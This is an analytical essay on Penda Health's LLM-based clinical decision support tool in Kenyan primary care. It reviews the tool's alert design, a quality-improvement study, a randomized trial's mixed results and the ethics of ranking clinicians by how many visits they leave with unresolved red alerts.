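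Penda's own staff audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could grade. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that an outside panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8 percent. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two reviews probably applied different standards. The panel considered only 37 of the 115 a major concern. At that lower rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about 8 percent.

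Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of the 115 cases and partly adopted it in 42, or 58 percent in all. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on only 22 percent of the beneficial advice. The two rates are not directly comparable. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing would then count as having followed harmful advice, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to leaving notes alone being easier than changing them. The endorsement may still have caused harm if it stopped a clinician from reconsidering.

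### Building the background version

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version of the tool that checks every visit in the background. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red produces an interruptive alert, a pop-up that she must view and acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her plan unchanged. The tool stays at A1 on Liu and Liu's scale because it never prepares an order.

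Penda first tried calling the model only when a patient left the consulting room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. After several attempts, the team settled on an earlier trigger, and the EHR now calls the model whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, and clicks elsewhere.

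This trigger misfired if a clinician acknowledged a red pop-up about the patient's main complaint when she was only halfway through her notes. The EHR treated the click as a sign that she had finished and sent the incomplete notes to the model. The model then returned another red response about details she had not yet typed, and acknowledging that one could start the cycle again. Engineers found the problem in testing and changed the trigger to exclude acknowledgements.

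Written instructions set the threshold for each colour, with definitions and examples of what should count as red, yellow or green. Penda's examples classify missing vital signs as red, since a clinician can hardly choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them. In early testing, the model also returned red for many gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required far more documentation than Penda's clinics could manage, so the team loosened the threshold for history.

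A threshold written in words is harder to adjust than a number. A hospital that moves a threshold from 0.25 to 0.27 can count from its old records how many alerts the change would have removed. If Penda rewords an instruction, it has to rerun the model on old notes to learn what changed. It would have to do the same after switching to a new model, which might respond differently to the same words.

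In the first design, the screen stayed blank when the model flagged no concerns. Clinicians could not tell this from a response that was still loading, so they waited in case a yellow or red alert appeared. Showing a green check mark instead of a blank screen solved the problem.

After launch, Penda's staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found a more serious delay. The tool's responses often came too late to be useful. Testing had missed this because the delay grew with the number of clinicians using the tool at once. Engineers rewrote the code and reduced the average response time to under three seconds.

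Clinicians had to make some of the adjustments. Those who wrote their notes after the visit sometimes received a warning about a prescription when the patient had already collected the medicine. Penda coached them to type their notes during the visit and wait for the model's response before moving to the next step.

### The "left in red" rate

To find out whether clinicians acted on the warnings, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's final response in at least one category was red. For example, a red pop-up might appear when a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a child with an ordinary cold. If she removes the antibiotic, the model checks the visit again and probably returns green. If she acknowledges the pop-up but keeps the antibiotic, the visit is left in red.

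Like an override rate, the left-in-red rate does not show why clinicians left an alert unresolved, as Korom and colleagues acknowledge.

Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians and ran it in silent mode for the rest, which showed how often visits would end with a red alert if clinicians didn't see the alerts. At first the tool made little difference, and 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with a red alert in both groups. Penda's reviewers thought the red alerts were generally good, so they were concerned that clinicians ignored so many.

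From March 2025, Penda campaigned to change this. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and teaching sessions presented real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Penda also sent each clinician in the AI group their left-in-red rate and their decile rank among colleagues. Many were surprised by how they compared.

| | AI group, start | AI group, end | Silent-mode group |
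|---|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red | 35–40% | 20% | 40% at the end |
| Visits with a red first response in any category | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |

The fall to 20 percent cannot be credited to the coaching and rankings alone, because Penda made the tool faster and more reliable at about the same time. The drop in red first responses suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some problems before the model flagged them. They may also have learned to write notes that the model would not flag. Notes in the AI group were about 100 characters longer than in the other group.

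Independent physicians later rated a sample of the visits, which offers a check on what the colours mean.

| Final response in that category | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors | Errors in choosing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

For diagnosis and treatment, errors were most common in visits left in red, so the left-in-red rate does measure something important. For tests, the colour had almost no relation to errors. A third of the treatment plans that received a green check mark still contained an error in the raters' view, so a clinician who takes green to mean that the plan is correct could be open to automation bias.

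### The 2025 quality-improvement study

The physicians' ratings came from a study that Penda and OpenAI ran during the rollout, from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly assigned about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use AI Consult. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits, but the visit counts for the two groups add up to 39,579.

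A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know that the study concerned an AI tool or which clinicians had used it. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on history, tests, diagnosis and treatment, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error. The main results cover the period from March 1, when the coaching began.

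| | Relative reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnosis errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. The improvement is worthwhile, but by the raters' standard about half of visits with the tool still had a treatment error.

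The study's size, random assignment and blinded raters make it good evidence that the records improved. It is weaker evidence about care, because the raters saw only what clinicians had written. If a clinician had always asked about allergies but began to record the answer only when the model prompted her, her history score would rise without any change for the patient. History, which depends most on what the clinician writes down, improved the most. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. This disagreement adds noise, which may have hidden part of the effect.

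Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. The models' ratings showed reductions in treatment errors of 19 and 22 percent, compared with 13 percent in the physicians' ratings. One possible reason is that clinicians had revised their notes until a similar model no longer flagged problems, so ratings by a model may overstate the tool's benefit.

The study calls for some caution because OpenAI made the model, funded the research, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. Blinding limited the company's influence on individual ratings, but the choice of measures and comparisons was not independent. The study is also a preprint.

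Patients fared about the same in both groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39 percent of patients answered the follow-up call. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

Penda received safety reports on 12 patients during the study, two of whom died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool. The model, running in silent mode, had returned several red responses that nobody saw. The other was an infant with low oxygen, seen by a clinician in the AI group. The model had recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not appear reliably at that stage, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. In three other cases in the AI group,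 the tool failed to suggest a safer course, for example when a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new danger.

### The randomized trial

A separate trial set out to measure AI Consult's effect on patients' health rather than on their records. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it.

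The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

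Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers estimate that the effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more failure per 1,000 patients. Six patients died and 27 were hospitalized during the trial, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

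The physicians also reviewed records from 2,000 visits and rated the AI group's higher. The AI group's odds of a better rating were about 70 percent higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But treatment of particular conditions did not clearly improve. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, clinicians correctly prescribed or withheld antibiotics for 42 percent in the AI group and 46 percent in the control group. The two groups detected high blood pressure and malnutrition about equally well. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but they leave open how far the better notes reflected better care.

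The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers assumed the tool would halve treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent, which was ambitious for comments on a clinician's notes. This assumption was a larger problem than the failure rate. The control group's rate was 2.0 percent, as planned, although Agweyu and colleagues write that failures were rarer than expected. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

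Previous use of the tool may also have narrowed the gap between the groups. The trial began four days after the quality-improvement study ended and assigned clinicians afresh, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just used AI Consult for weeks. If they had learned from it, their patients would have benefited too.

The trial had independent funding from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded. A newer model might give better advice, but the benefit would still depend on clinicians using it.

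### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

The raw treatment failure rates slightly favour the control group, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, while the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours the AI. News reports could therefore describe the trial in opposite ways. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, 2.2 percent with the AI and 2.0 percent without it, whereas Michigan Public describes a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

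The probable cause is an uneven mix of clinics. The researchers randomized clinicians across the whole network rather than within each clinic, and some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than the other. At Zimmerman, the largest, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at one clinic are more likely to have a treatment failure regardless of who treats them, the group with more patients from that clinic will look worse.

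An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 failures in 1,000 (4%) | 90 in 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 40 in 4,000 (1%) | 15 in 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 80 in 5,000 (1.6%) | 105 in 5,000 (2.1%) |

Failures are a quarter less common with AI at each clinic. They are more common with AI overall because most of the AI group's patients attended the clinic with sicker patients. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results. Agweyu and colleagues also adjusted for the individual clinician, since one clinician with many patients and an unusual number of failures could distort the totals.

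The adjusted figure is the better guide to the tool's effect, but it depends on a statistical model and fewer than 200 failures. The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Neither odds ratio establishes that the tool helped or harmed patients.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

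The trial also provides some of the best evidence on how clinicians handle good and bad advice in live care. The six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8 percent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0 percent neutral and 4.2 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. Readers can use the counts in the trial's flow diagram to break down the clinicians' responses by the quality of the advice.

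| Physicians' rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians showed some ability to recognize unsafe advice, since they rejected it outright nearly twice as often as good advice. But they followed it in full just as often as good advice, and at least partly in 25 of 42 cases (60 percent), close to the 58 percent for harmful advice from the on-request version. With only 42 cases, the true share of unsafe advice that clinicians reject could be anywhere from about 27 to 56 percent. Even at the top of that range, clinician review would not be a dependable barrier.

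The physicians judged 71.6 percent of clinicians' decisions unjustified. This is not the rate of poor care across all visits, because the sample contained only red alerts and the clinician had followed part of the advice in 487 of the 716 unjustified decisions. A clinician who ordered one of two recommended tests might fall into this group.

The verdicts may also largely reflect whether the reviewers agreed with the AI. The reviewers called 180 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice fully justified, and clinicians had fully followed safe advice exactly 180 times. They called only 18 of the 232 outright rejections justified, and clinicians had rejected unsafe advice 17 times. The totals match closely but don't prove that these were the same cases. If the reviewers judged mainly by the quality of the advice, they gave little weight to reasons missing from the record, such as a patient being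 unable to afford a test or refusing to wait for the result.

Still, clinicians did not follow 206 pieces of advice that the physicians considered sound. Those patients could not benefit from the model's accuracy, and a more accurate model would not necessarily persuade the same clinicians. Penda had the same problem in its first month with the background version, before the coaching.

### Whether rankings respect autonomy

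Penda's rankings were meant to reduce this neglect, and there is a reasonable case for them. Most red alerts were sound, so a clinician who leaves many visits in red is probably missing chances to help patients. Penda relied on praise and coaching, and Korom and colleagues mention no penalties. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4 percent in the month before the coaching began to 13 percent afterward, although the 4 percent figure is imprecise and the faster software could account for some of the gain.

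The rate counts a correct rejection of the tool's advice as a failure. One clinician complained that the tool returned red for injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Keeping the injection was presumably right for the patient, but it would worsen the clinician's rank, while following bad advice would improve it. By the end of the study, the clinicians with the lowest rates left almost no visits in red. If about 4 of every 100 red alerts are unsafe or inappropriate, a clinician who clears all 100 has probably accepted some bad advice or reworded the notes until the alert cleared.

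Ranking clinicians by decile also puts someone at the bottom however well everyone performs. The ranking may not have helped those who needed it most, because the clinicians with the highest rates did worse again towards the end of the study. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged.

Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's statement that AI can fit into clinical work without undermining clinician autonomy. The trial only partly supports this. It added no incentives or enforcement, so it did not test the rankings, and it did not measure whether clinicians felt free to disagree. On autonomy, Agweyu and colleagues cite interviews by Obong'o and colleagues, but the clinicians interviewed had used the on-request version and had not yet encountered compulsory pop-ups.

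Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a case in which the tool gave advice but left the decision to her. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow message suggested that she check his heart, because his pulse was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The message helped without a compulsory pop-up or a ranking, but one case cannot show how often yellow messages help. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time.

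Penda's clinicians were formally free to reject any advice, but the rankings slightly penalized them for doing so, even when they were right. Sharing each clinician's left-in-red rate privately, as a starting point for coaching, is easier to defend than ranking people by it. Before Penda compares clinicians, reviewers could read a sample of each one's charts, remove the visits where leaving the alert in red was correct, and add those where the clinician followed unsafe advice. The clinician who kept the injection would then no longer lose rank for it.
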